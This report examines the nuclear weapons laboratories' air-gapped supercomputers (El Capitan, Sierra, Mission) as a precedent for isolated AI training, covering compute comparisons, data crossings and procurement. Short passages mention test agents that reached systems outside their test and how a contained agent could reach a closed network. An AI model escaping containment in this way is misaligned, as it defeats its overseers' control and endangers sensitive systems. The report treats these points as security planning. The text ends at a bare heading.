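# Classified supercomputing at the US nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent for isolated AI training

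## The weapons laboratories, their machines and what isolation means

Three US national laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Lawrence Livermore in California and Los Alamos in New Mexico design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, also in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts. The three are usually called the tri-labs and belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons. For their weapons work, they run some of the largest computers in the world on networks with no connection to the internet. People who worry that an advanced AI system will be stolen or will act beyond its bounds now cite these computers as a working precedent. It is an open question whether the precedent fits a machine many times larger and built for a different job.

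### Why the laboratories simulate

Until 1992 the laboratories could test a weapon directly by exploding one underground. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests in roughly 40 years, according to NNSA's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2022). *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) puts the rate at the height of the Cold War at about one explosion a week. The last test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. That year President George H. W. Bush signed a law that contained a nine-month moratorium, and the halt continued after the nine months ended. *Stockpile Stewardship*, an overview from the Nevada National Security Site (NNSS), the former test site, describes the halt as voluntary.

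The weapons' designers had expected to replace each type about every 25 years, but the weapons stayed in service. The laboratories now had to assess every weapon system each year and vouch for weapons well past that age, without nuclear tests to resolve doubts. NNSA responded with stockpile stewardship, which uses inspections of ageing weapons, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and computer simulations to combine their results.

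The laboratories had long used simulation, but they had relied on nuclear tests to correct it. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, describes the earlier practice at Livermore. Designers adjusted a code until its result matched a test, then trusted it for similar devices under similar conditions. Without new tests, and with parts ageing into states the laboratories had never tested, those adjustments were no longer reliable, and the codes had to model the physics accurately without them. They also had to do it in three dimensions, because a two-dimensional code typically assumes that the device is symmetrical about an axis, and a weapon that ages unevenly is not. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this meant problems thousands to millions of times larger than the state of the art in the early 1990s.

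NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program, which began in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, pays for the codes and the machines. Its founders aimed to run a first, coarse three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon within ten years, on a computer that could do 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That was about 10,000 times the performance they started from. Livermore met the target in 2005 with a machine named Purple.

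Routine use took far longer. McCoy and colleagues write that three-dimensional codes fine enough for design and assessment were first demonstrated in about 2019, and they did not expect everyday use until 2025. Insiders wrote both histories to celebrate the program, but they are fairly candid about this delay. Public money funded the program throughout those thirty years, but McCoy and colleagues describe a general decline in NNSA's computing budgets after the purchase of Purple.

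### The machines

*2022 ASC Computing Strategy* (Hoang, Lang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main classes of computer that the ASC program buys. An Advanced Technology System (ATS) is one of the program's few leading machines and runs the largest simulations. It uses new and partly unproven technology, and the program pays the manufacturer for development work years before delivery. The program installs a new ATS roughly every three years, alternating between California and New Mexico. Once an ATS is in general service on the classified network, users at all three laboratories compete for time on it through a common proposal process.

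A Commodity Technology System (CTS) is a smaller cluster of standard parts for everyday work. Lynx, a current example, has 952 nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster) and entered production at Livermore in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*). According to NNSA, the contract behind this generation of clusters provides at least $40 million for more than 40 petaFLOP/s across the three laboratories. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 40 petaFLOP/s is less than 2% of the peak speed of El Capitan, Livermore's present ATS.

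The program's leading machines appear below. The dates and speeds for Sierra and El Capitan come from Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*, those for Mission come from LANL's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), and the rest come from NNSA and from McCoy and colleagues.

| Year | Machine | Laboratory | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
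| 1996 | ASCI Red | Sandia | First machine to pass 1 teraFLOP/s (a trillion operations a second) |
| 1998 | ASCI Blue Pacific and ASCI Blue Mountain | Livermore and Los Alamos | Rival designs from IBM and SGI |
| 2005 | Purple | Livermore | 100 teraFLOP/s, the ten-year target |
| 2007 | BlueGene/L | Livermore | First to pass 500 teraFLOP/s |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos | First to pass 1 petaFLOP/s |
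| 2012 | Sequoia | Livermore | About 1.6 million processor cores |
| Mid-2010s | Trinity (ATS-1) | Los Alamos | First large, complex 3D simulations at realistic resolution |
| 2018 | Sierra (ATS-2) | Livermore | 125 petaFLOP/s, mostly from graphics processors |
| 2022 (planned) | Crossroads (ATS-3) | Los Alamos | Over five times Trinity's memory bandwidth |
| 2024 | El Capitan (ATS-4) | Livermore | 2.79 exaFLOP/s (2,790 petaFLOP/s) |
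| 2026–2028 (on order) | Mission (ATS-5) | Los Alamos | Separate sections for simulation and AI |

Livermore shut down Sierra in October 2025 after about seven years of classified simulations, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. Mission is the next machine to arrive. NNSA (2026) unveiled plans in July for Mission and a second Los Alamos machine, Vision, both from Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia processors. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, gives 2028 as the date for Vision.

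Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space", according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25*, and LANL intends to use one of the machine's three sections, Sandstone, partly to train AI models with more than 500 billion parameters. The laboratories are therefore planning some isolated AI training of their own.

### What isolation means

The machines are isolated because they hold Restricted Data, a legal category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers secret information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the special nuclear material they need. Unlike most government secrets, this information is classified from the moment it exists, without an official deciding to classify it. An AI developer has no such rule and must decide for itself which files, logs and results are sensitive.

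Access depends on a person's clearance as well as on the network. The DOE's Q clearance, which requires a background investigation, gives access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information. In the 1990s, Livermore moved a new computer, supplied by the British-owned firm Meiko, to the classified side before finding serious faults in its performance. Most of Meiko's engineers were UK citizens, and McCoy and colleagues recall that staff had to escort them around the machine room while they worked on it. Frontier AI developers also depend on foreign staff and on their suppliers' engineers, so a clearance rule like the laboratories' would affect a large part of the workforce.

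An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet or less trusted networks. A firewall, by contrast, filters an existing connection, so an attacker can look for a mistake in the filter. To reach an air-gapped system, an attacker needs another way in, such as an insider, a contaminated software update or a tampered component. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* likewise warns that classified weapons systems are not immune to cyberattack, even though they sit on air-gapped networks.

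Livermore has an unclassified network, the Open Computing Facility (OCF), and a classified one, the Secure Computing Facility (SCF), on which El Capitan runs. The OCF is divided into a Collaboration Zone and a more tightly controlled Restricted Zone. McCoy and colleagues describe the computers, tools and programming methods on the classified and unclassified sides as almost identical today, which lets staff do much of their development on the unclassified side. Until the late 1990s, Livermore had no lasting unclassified computing service for its own programs, and its scientists outside the weapons program had to find a partner inside it to get time on the classified machines. A national computing center for energy research operated on the Livermore site from 1974 until the mid-1990s, but it served researchers across the country.

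Data still has to move between unclassified and classified networks. New software can enter a classified network over a one-way link, which carries data only from the unclassified side to the classified side. The link is often an optical fibre with a transmitter at the unclassified end, a receiver at the classified end, and no equipment for sending anything back. Taking results out requires a separate, controlled transfer. The laboratories also connect their classified networks to one another over encrypted links, so an isolated machine in New Mexico can have users in California.

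The laboratories' machines are isolated in the sense that they have no path to the internet. They are on a large closed network with a small number of guarded crossings, and its security depends heavily on those crossings and the people who operate them. Isolation does not require the government to do everything itself. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret-level Restricted Data, set up in collaboration with Amazon Web Services.

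### Terms from computing and AI

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed is FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Published peak speeds are theoretical. The share of the peak that a real job achieves, called its utilization, is often well below half.

FP64 is a 64-bit number format with about 16 significant digits of precision. Most physics simulations need that precision. A weapons code advances through a long series of small time steps, each starting from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow into large ones.

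BF16 is a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. AI training mostly uses BF16 or smaller formats, and it tolerates the low precision because each step is only a small, noisy correction. Chips can do many more operations per second in BF16 than in FP64, so speeds quoted in the two formats aren't directly comparable. Hoang and colleagues complained in 2022 that the rise of machine learning had led manufacturers away from the high-precision arithmetic that scientific computing needs.

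Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying most of the cost of making it. The weights are small compared with the machine that produced them. A model with 500 billion weights stored in BF16, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The machine processes a very large amount of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at each step. This often takes weeks or months, with thousands of chips exchanging results throughout. The total work in FLOP is the peak speed times the utilization times the running time in seconds. A machine with a BF16 peak of 1 exaFLOP/s, at 40% utilization, would do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

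### The proposal to train AI in isolation

Fear of theft by foreign states is the older motive for isolation. CSIS describes unreleased model weights and training data as high-value targets because a country short of computing power could use them to catch up. It cites FBI officials' warnings that China and other states are targeting US AI companies, and breaches OpenAI reported in its own systems that targeted details of model design. Neither example is a known theft of a leading model's weights. The concern is based on the attackers' motive and record, and on how easily someone with access can move a terabyte of data.

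A newer motive for isolation is to contain the AI systems themselves. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending requests over a network. In 2026, some agents under test reached systems outside the test. An air gap helps prevent this because an agent cannot exploit a flaw in a connection that does not exist. But the agent could still reach anything else on the closed network, which at a weapons laboratory would include the most sensitive files in the building.

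In its 2024 work on securing model weights, RAND, a US policy research organization, sorted protective measures into five levels. For the highest, meant to withstand the most capable states, it called for completely isolated networks for training and research. The weapons laboratories are an obvious place to look for evidence that this can work, because they have kept world-class computers off the internet for decades while hundreds of people did useful work on them. But the results of a weapons simulation can stay on isolated networks permanently, whereas a company trains a model to sell its use to customers who are nearly all on the internet.

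The main objection to isolated training is delay. A developer would need new buildings, cleared staff and a way to maintain software without downloads. Critics expect this to take months or years, during which less careful competitors would move ahead. As an early indication of the wait, LANL expects Mission's two largest deliveries, including the section for AI training, in September 2027, and the start of classified production six months later, in March 2028. Isolation accounts for only part of those six months, because any computer of this size needs testing before use, and LANL does not say how much.

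## How El Capitan and Sierra compare with frontier AI training clusters

El Capitan ranks second among the world's supercomputers, but the largest AI data center has more than 30 times its AI training capacity. The ranking measures FP64 arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and most owners of large AI sites never submit their systems for ranking.

### The TOP500 ranking

Researchers have published the TOP500 list of supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners enter a computer by submitting its score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations in FP64. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 and lost it in June 2026 to LineShine, a previously unlisted Chinese machine in Shenzhen. The top ten did not change in November 2026, so El Capitan is still second (TOP500, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in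 the world crown* (2026) gives the scores as 2.198 exaFLOP/s for LineShine and 1.809 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan.

HPL suits modern processors unusually well because it multiplies large blocks of numbers, so a chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many operations. In many simulations, a chip uses a number only once or twice and then waits for the next one. Machines score far lower on a second benchmark, HPCG, which imitates that pattern. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its HPL score. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine with a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score, reaches 16.00. HPL rank is therefore only a rough guide to performance, even for physics simulations.

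LineShine is less suited to AI because it has no accelerators, the processors that do low-precision arithmetic quickly. It came fourth on a mixed-precision version of HPL. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports its score on that test as 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its FP64 result. Experts told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that the June result did not mean China had the fastest computer for AI work.

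Many of the largest AI machines are also missing from the list. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with Nvidia H100 processors, is in seventh place, but none of the AI sites described below is in the top ten. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest ever, while AI companies were buying more hardware than anyone had before. The list's organizers say that "growth has indeed shifted toward AI factories", according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

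### Size, power and cost

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. *Largest AI Data Center* explains that Epoch compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100. These chips run about half as fast in BF16, so one H100-equivalent is about 0.99 petaFLOP/s in that format.

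El Capitan's processor, the AMD MI300A, is almost exactly one H100-equivalent. AMD rates it at 980.6 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and between 61.3 and 122.6 teraFLOP/s in FP64, depending on the type of operation. AMD also quotes twice the BF16 speed for matrices in which many entries are zero, but ordinary training does not benefit from this. El Capitan's chips are therefore comparable with those in the AI clusters of 2024, but it has far fewer chips than today's clusters.

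The AI figures in this table come from Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 1*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 2*. The latest power and computing figures for Colossus 2 come from the general page of Epoch's database. The BF16 column converts H100-equivalents as above. Epoch does not estimate FP64 speeds.

| System | Date | Accelerators | FP64 peak (exaFLOP/s) | BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Cost |
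|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 2018 | 17,280 Nvidia V100 | 0.125 | About 2.2 (in FP16) | About 7.4 on HPL | Part of a $325 million order for two machines |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 2.79 | 43.7 | 34.8 peak, 29.7 on HPL | About $600 million |
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 150,000 Nvidia H100 and 50,000 H200 | No estimate | 198 | 278 | $10.5 billion |
| New Carlisle | December 2025 | Over 500,000 Amazon Trainium2 | No estimate | 466 | 626 | $23.7 billion |
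| New Carlisle | October 2026 | Amazon Trainium2 | No estimate | 810 | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | About 400,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | No estimate | 1,010 | 824 | $31.2 billion |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | At least 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | No estimate | 1,460 | 1,246 | About $47 billion |

Sierra's V100 processors predate BF16, so its entry uses FP16, an older 16-bit format with comparable speed. Models can be trained in FP16, but this takes extra care because it covers a much narrower range of values than BF16.

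Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. Its rank changes from month to month. Its capacity was 946 MW in September. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still listed it at 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. Epoch later raised its figure to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 back in first place. Epoch's published cost of $35.8 billion is for the 946 MW stage, and the table scales it up at the same cost per megawatt.

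All the AI figures are estimates, and Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch also inferred some of the dates. For example, Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, and Epoch assumed the last two would be working by 1 November because an earlier building had taken about as long. The power column counts only the computing hardware at the AI sites, not the cooling. The costs are harder to compare because Epoch estimates the capital cost of a data center, while El Capitan's $600 million is the price of a computer installed in an existing one.

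El Capitan was already behind frontier AI clusters when Livermore accepted it in October 2024. Colossus 1 had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents the month before, 2.3 times El Capitan's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now has an estimated 33 times El Capitan's capacity, or between 24 and 47 times if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. If the record kept doubling at that rate, a classified machine with a service life like Sierra's seven years would fall behind by a much larger factor before it retired.

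### How long a training run would take

El Capitan's training speed follows from the chip count. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, counts 11,136 nodes with four MI300A processors each. With an assumed utilization of 40%, the calculation is:

- 11,136 × 4 = 44,544 chips
- 44,544 × 980.6 × 10¹² = 4.37 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at peak
- 4.37 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 = 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in practice

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the practical speed, that would take 1.14 million seconds, or 13 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, would take 331 days.

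Sierra's 17,280 chips, at about 125 teraFLOP/s each in FP16, give a peak of 2.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, the GPT-4 run would have taken 268 days. The larger run would have taken 18 years, far longer than the machine was in service.

| Utilization | El Capitan, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | El Capitan, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Sierra, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Sierra, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 days | 662 days | 536 days | 37 years |
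| 30% | 18 days | 442 days | 357 days | 24 years |
| 40% | 13 days | 331 days | 268 days | 18 years |
| 50% | 11 days | 265 days | 214 days | 15 years |

Livermore's acceptance tests for El Capitan included LBANN, a program for training neural networks, but *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists the tests without their results. The nearest public evidence on whether 40% is realistic comes from Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine from the same manufacturer with an earlier AMD processor. Dash et al. (2023) reported reaching 38% of Frontier's peak with a model of 22 billion weights and 32% with one of a trillion, on no more than 3,072 processors. Singh et al. (2024) used about 16,000 of its processors and measured 1.38 exaFLOP/s in BF16, about 22% of peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s.

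So 40% is what a well-prepared commercial team achieves on hardware it knows. A planner should expect less on the whole of El Capitan, at least at first. At the 22% that Singh and colleagues measured, the GPT-4 run would take 24 days and the larger one would take 602 days.

El Capitan's half-precision peak is also in some doubt. A hardware table from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists it as 18.2 exaFLOP/s, about 40% of what AMD's specification implies, and does not explain the difference. If the lower figure were right, the two runs would take 32 and 793 days at 40% utilization. AMD's figure is probably the better basis, because El Capitan scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision benchmark in 2025. That would be 92% of the lower peak, an implausibly high efficiency for a whole machine. The disagreement over the node count matters much less, because Livermore's *Reference Systems*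 gives 11,520 nodes in total, about 3% more than Lockwood does.

El Capitan could do 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, which is seven times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and a little over a quarter of that of Grok 4. The largest classified machine could therefore have trained a leading 2023 model in weeks, but would need most of a year to train a leading model from mid-2025. At the same utilization, Colossus 2 could do the Grok 4 training run in ten days.

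Epoch warns that a site may divide its capacity among many jobs and users, so a fairer comparison would use only part of Colossus 2. A training run using a third of the site would still have 11 times El Capitan's capacity, and El Capitan would need about two years and nine months to do what that run did in 90 days.

### How the workloads differ

On paper, El Capitan's design is suitable for AI training. Its larger differences from frontier training clusters are in how people use it.

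A weapons code divides space into small cells, called zones, and calculates how the material in each one moves and heats up. LeGendre and Bertsch describe an unclassified example in which Ares, a Livermore physics code, simulated an instability between two fluids with 97.5 billion zones. It ran four times as fast on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, an eightfold gain per node. Peak FP64 performance per node rose by a similar factor. El Capitan's MI300A is 8 to 16 times as fast in BF16 as in FP64, but a code like Ares doesn't use that extra capacity.

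In a simulation, each chip holds a block of neighbouring zones and mainly needs from other chips the values along the edges of the adjoining blocks. A training run usually splits a copy of the model across each group of chips and gives each group different text to process. At every step, all the groups have to combine their proposed corrections to the weights before any can continue, so one slow chip or cable can hold up the whole machine.

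El Capitan's network could probably carry this traffic. A model with 500 billion weights, split across groups of 512 chips, would make 87 groups. Each chip would have about 2 GB of corrections to combine with its counterparts in the other groups. The usual method sends about twice that amount, which takes about 0.16 seconds over a link of 200 gigabits a second. If each step covers 16 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), the arithmetic takes about 2.7 seconds at 40% utilization. Real networks are slower than their rated speed, and splitting the model within each group adds more traffic, but communication could take several times longer than this estimate and still take less time than the arithmetic.

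El Capitan also has enough memory for training. The weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages take about 16 bytes per weight, or 8 terabytes for a model with 500 billion weights, and El Capitan has about 5,700 terabytes. Intermediate results take up more memory, but the model would still fit many times over. A large simulation can use far more of the machine's memory, since a finer mesh always needs more.

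Simulations and training runs both save checkpoints, copies of their state from which they can restart after a failure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) lists a main file system of 401 petabytes that can move at least 2.6 terabytes a second, and a faster store of 21 petabytes close to the nodes. Writing the 8 terabytes of training state to the main file system would take about three seconds. Saving the full state of a simulation that filled the machine's memory would take more than half an hour. The laboratories have thus built more storage than language-model training would need for checkpoints. However, every training checkpoint contains a full copy of the weights, so the storage system needs as much protection as the processors.

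Failures become more frequent as machines grow. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same interruption rate per chip, a job on all of El Capitan would stop about every 70 minutes, and one on 440,000 chips about every seven minutes. These are crude extrapolations from one company's hardware, but they suggest that a much larger isolated cluster would need automatic recovery and a steady supply of spare parts and technicians inside the secure site.

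Restarting such a job can overwhelm the shared file system and slow down everyone else, because thousands of nodes search it for the same libraries at once. To prevent this, Livermore uses Spindle, a tool that fetches the files and keeps copies on the nodes. LeGendre and Bertsch write that El Capitan is the first system to run Spindle by default, and that the laboratory tuned it partly for AI work. A builder of an isolated AI cluster could adopt this practice directly.

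El Capitan and frontier training clusters differ more sharply in how long their jobs run. El Capitan's first winning HPL run took 1.75 hours, according to Lockwood, so its rank doesn't show that it could keep a single job going for weeks. Its users also don't normally have the whole machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan* describes it as a shared resource with limits on jobs, and the largest of the three demonstrations that LeGendre and Bertsch highlight, a wind-tunnel simulation, used 4,096 nodes. At 40% utilization, the GPT-4 run would take 72 days on the 2,048 nodes that Ares used, or two weeks on the full machine, which would shut out users at all three laboratories for that time.

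A developer's final training run might involve a single job and a small team. The experiments that precede it are more like the laboratories' use of their machines, with many researchers submitting jobs of different sizes and wanting results quickly. The laboratories' experience of running a shared machine in isolation is therefore more relevant to these experiments than one might expect from the differences between physics and AI.

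Training also requires far more outside data than a weapons simulation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 500 billion weights would therefore use about 6.7 trillion tokens, or some 27 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. Images and video would add much more. A simulation starts from a description of the device and tables of material properties, many of which are already on the classified network. Its results can stay there too, unlike a model trained for sale.

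### Reinforcement learning and serving customers

Developers now follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the new weights.

During reinforcement learning, a model chooses actions and runs programs it has written, thousands of times in parallel and often with access to a command line and other software. A weapons code does neither, since it only solves equations that people wrote. An isolated site would have to supply the model's tools and test environments locally, including copies of any websites or code libraries that the tasks depend on. It would also have to keep the model's programs away from the rest of the closed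 network, which the laboratories' rules for human users were not written to do.

The hardware is also less efficient in this stage. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read all the weights used for each token. If 16 MI300A chips hold a model of 500 billion weights in BF16, and every token uses all of them, the chips must read a terabyte per token. Each chip can read about 5.3 terabytes a second from memory, so together they take about 12 milliseconds per token. That allows about 85 tokens a second, although the chips have enough arithmetic capacity for more than 15,000. Producing many answers at once closes much of this gap, but this is harder when attempts are long and finish at different times. The 40% in the earlier calculation therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning, and a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would need a larger machine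 than the FLOP count implies.

Serving a model to customers uses the chips in the same way, but the requests come from outside. Colossus 2 has three users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor, and Epoch does not break down its capacity between training and serving. An air-gapped machine cannot answer customers on the internet. The laboratories' customers are inside the boundary with the machine, and staff there already use some AI models on classified networks. A commercial developer would have to copy the finished weights to separate, internet-connected data centers and protect them there by other means.

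That division would make the isolated site smaller, since only research, training and reinforcement learning would have to be inside, but it would still be larger than any site the laboratories have run. Even if those activities used only a third of the power of a site like Colossus 2, they would draw about 415 MW, about 12 times El Capitan's peak.

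## Buying the machine

El Capitan took six and a half years to buy, from the request for proposals in April 2018 to acceptance in October 2024, and Sierra took about four. A request issued that early cannot describe the machine in detail because its processors do not exist yet. Livermore has therefore developed a type of contract that leaves much of the hardware open and judges the machine by how fast it runs chosen programs. Isolation affects the purchase only modestly, mainly by limiting what the manufacturer can see of the work and which suppliers the laboratory can trust.

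### From mission need to acceptance

The process starts inside the government, where the program has to document its need for a new machine and find the money. Funding for El Capitan nearly fell short. McCoy and colleagues recall that the budget plan allowed $250 million for a machine they expected to cost $600 million. Energy Secretary Rick Perry visited Livermore in March 2018 and asked whether the weapons program was really going to do without an exascale machine (one that passes 1 exaFLOP/s). He then requested a budget that would include one. Livermore asked for about $500 million more over five years and received part of it. McCoy and colleagues think the machine would very likely have been smaller if Perry had not raised the matter.

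Livermore made both purchases jointly with Oak Ridge and Argonne, two DOE laboratories that do unclassified research. The collaboration is called CORAL, after the three names. A joint purchase offers manufacturers a larger sale, which helps when the buyers want new technology. According to Livermore, it also lets manufacturers answer one request instead of three.

| Step | CORAL (Sierra) | CORAL-2 (El Capitan) |
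|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | 6 January 2014, from Livermore | 9 April 2018, from Oak Ridge |
| Proposals | Due six weeks later | Four credible bids by mid-2018 |
| Manufacturer | IBM, with Nvidia processors | Cray, now part of HPE, with AMD processors |
| Delivery date first planned | 2017 | 2021–2023 |
| Acceptance | 2018 | October 2024 |
| Price | Part of a $325 million order for two machines | About $600 million |

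Livermore announced the Sierra contract in November 2014, ten months after the request for proposals (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Lawrence Livermore signs contract with IBM*, 2014). For CORAL-2, SAM Daily (2018) published a notice to manufacturers in February that a single request was coming. The request covered at least two exascale machines (Hoffman, *DOE Issues RFP for Supercomputer Development Projects Worth Up to $1.8B*, 2018). Each was expected to cost $400 million to $600 million (Radio Free HPC, *How Many Accelerators will it take to build an Exascale Machine?*), and El Capitan's price was at the top of that range.

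The requests separate mandatory requirements from targets. According to the Department of Energy's *CORAL Update for ASCAC* (2014), a bid had to include every mandatory requirement to be considered, but could leave out a target without being disqualified. The laboratories then planned two development contracts, one with each winning manufacturer, and three contracts to build machines.

A development contract pays for engineering that the manufacturer would not otherwise do, or would not do in time. Livermore and Oak Ridge chose the same manufacturer in both rounds, so they could share this cost. The work also produces small early versions of the machine. Livermore had five of these for El Capitan, the first in 2021. One, rzVernal, arrived in February 2022 and went through acceptance testing in March and April, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Level-2 Milestone 7907*.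 Programmers began moving the ASC program's codes to it in May, more than two years before Livermore accepted the full machine.

### Paying for results

This form of contract dates from the purchase of BlueGene/L in the early 2000s. Livermore wanted IBM to guarantee the machine's performance, and IBM's lawyers refused because the design was unfinished. Dave Nowak, who had led Livermore's side of the program, suggested starting with targets and agreeing on binding terms once both parties knew more. If they couldn't agree, they would part owing each other nothing.

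Livermore then paid IBM to help design and build a small test system. Once they had its results, the two sides met to decide whether to build the full machine, which could miss some targets and exceed others as long as it was good enough overall. McCoy and colleagues write that Livermore used the same model for Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan, and that other DOE laboratories adopted it.

The main targets describe what the machine must achieve and leave the choice of parts to the manufacturer. The CORAL figures below come from slides by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the CORAL-2 figures from McCoy and colleagues. Speed-ups are relative to the previous generation of machines.

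| Requirement | CORAL target | CORAL-2 minimum | CORAL-2 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on very large jobs | 4 times | 6 times | 12 times |
| Speed-up on many smaller jobs | 6 times | 6 times | 12 times |
| Memory | 4 petabytes | 4 petabytes | 10 petabytes |
| Time between failures that need human action | 6 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Maximum power | 20 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW |

El Capitan has about 5.7 petabytes of memory and draws up to 34.8 MW, so it meets the minimum requirement for each but neither goal. Its peak speed is 22 times Sierra's, while even the goal for working programs was only a 12-fold gain. A buyer that specified only peak speed could have got a much less useful machine.

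The benchmarks have to be unclassified, because bidders need to run them on their own equipment. Those in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *What is CORAL?* include HACC, which simulates the growth of structure in the universe; NAMD, which simulates molecules; and short extracts from larger codes. McCoy and colleagues concede that even the demanding benchmarks did not adequately represent the weapons codes, which combine many kinds of physics. When Livermore chose graphics processors for Sierra, it had never successfully run a large code of that kind on them.

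To reduce the risk, Livermore set up a Center of Excellence, where IBM and Nvidia engineers worked with its programmers. A Livermore work plan for 2016–17 describes a move from small stand-in programs to export-controlled production codes. Staff who worked on the unclassified codes passed on what they learned to those who worked on the classified ones. Adapting the codes took an estimated quarter of all coding effort over four years. Large weapons codes then ran at least ten times as fast as on the same number of nodes in a commodity cluster. Some of that effort would have been necessary on any network, but secrecy added a step between the chip experts and the programmers who knew the classified codes.

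### Choosing suppliers, chips and financing

The CORAL laboratories deliberately bought two different designs. As a precaution, the Office of Science, which funds Oak Ridge and Argonne, required those two to choose different manufacturers. Argonne's machine, Aurora, came from Intel and was due in 2018, but by April of that year Hoffman was reporting a date of 2021. The delay did not hold up Sierra or its Oak Ridge counterpart, both of which used IBM's design.

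There are now fewer manufacturers. IBM withdrew from the field after losing CORAL-2, and HPE absorbed Cray. McCoy and colleagues saw only HPE and Intel as likely bidders for the largest machines. In response, Livermore maintains its own operating system, TOSS, so that it can consider a company that makes good hardware but has no proven software.

For El Capitan, Livermore also put off choosing the chip. Cray's winning bid offered several kinds of node, and the laboratories could make the chip suppliers compete after choosing Cray. Oak Ridge, whose machine was due a year earlier, took an AMD processor close to the one in the bid. Livermore waited for the MI300A, whose general-purpose and graphics cores share one memory. The MI300A was a better chip, but its delays used up some of the time Livermore had set aside for problems.

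Livermore pays for such machines by lease-to-own, which spreads the price over several years and leaves the laboratory as the owner. For classified work, ownership is probably as important as the payment schedule, because equipment on an ordinary lease has to be returned, and a laboratory could not return storage that has held weapons data. A lender would have the same difficulty repossessing it. AI developers often borrow against their chips or rent them from cloud companies, so a developer planning an isolated site would have to settle in advance what happens to drives that have held model weights.

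### Near-failures

McCoy and colleagues write that every major system Livermore procured had "at least one near-death experience". Their accounts are useful because the causes varied so much.

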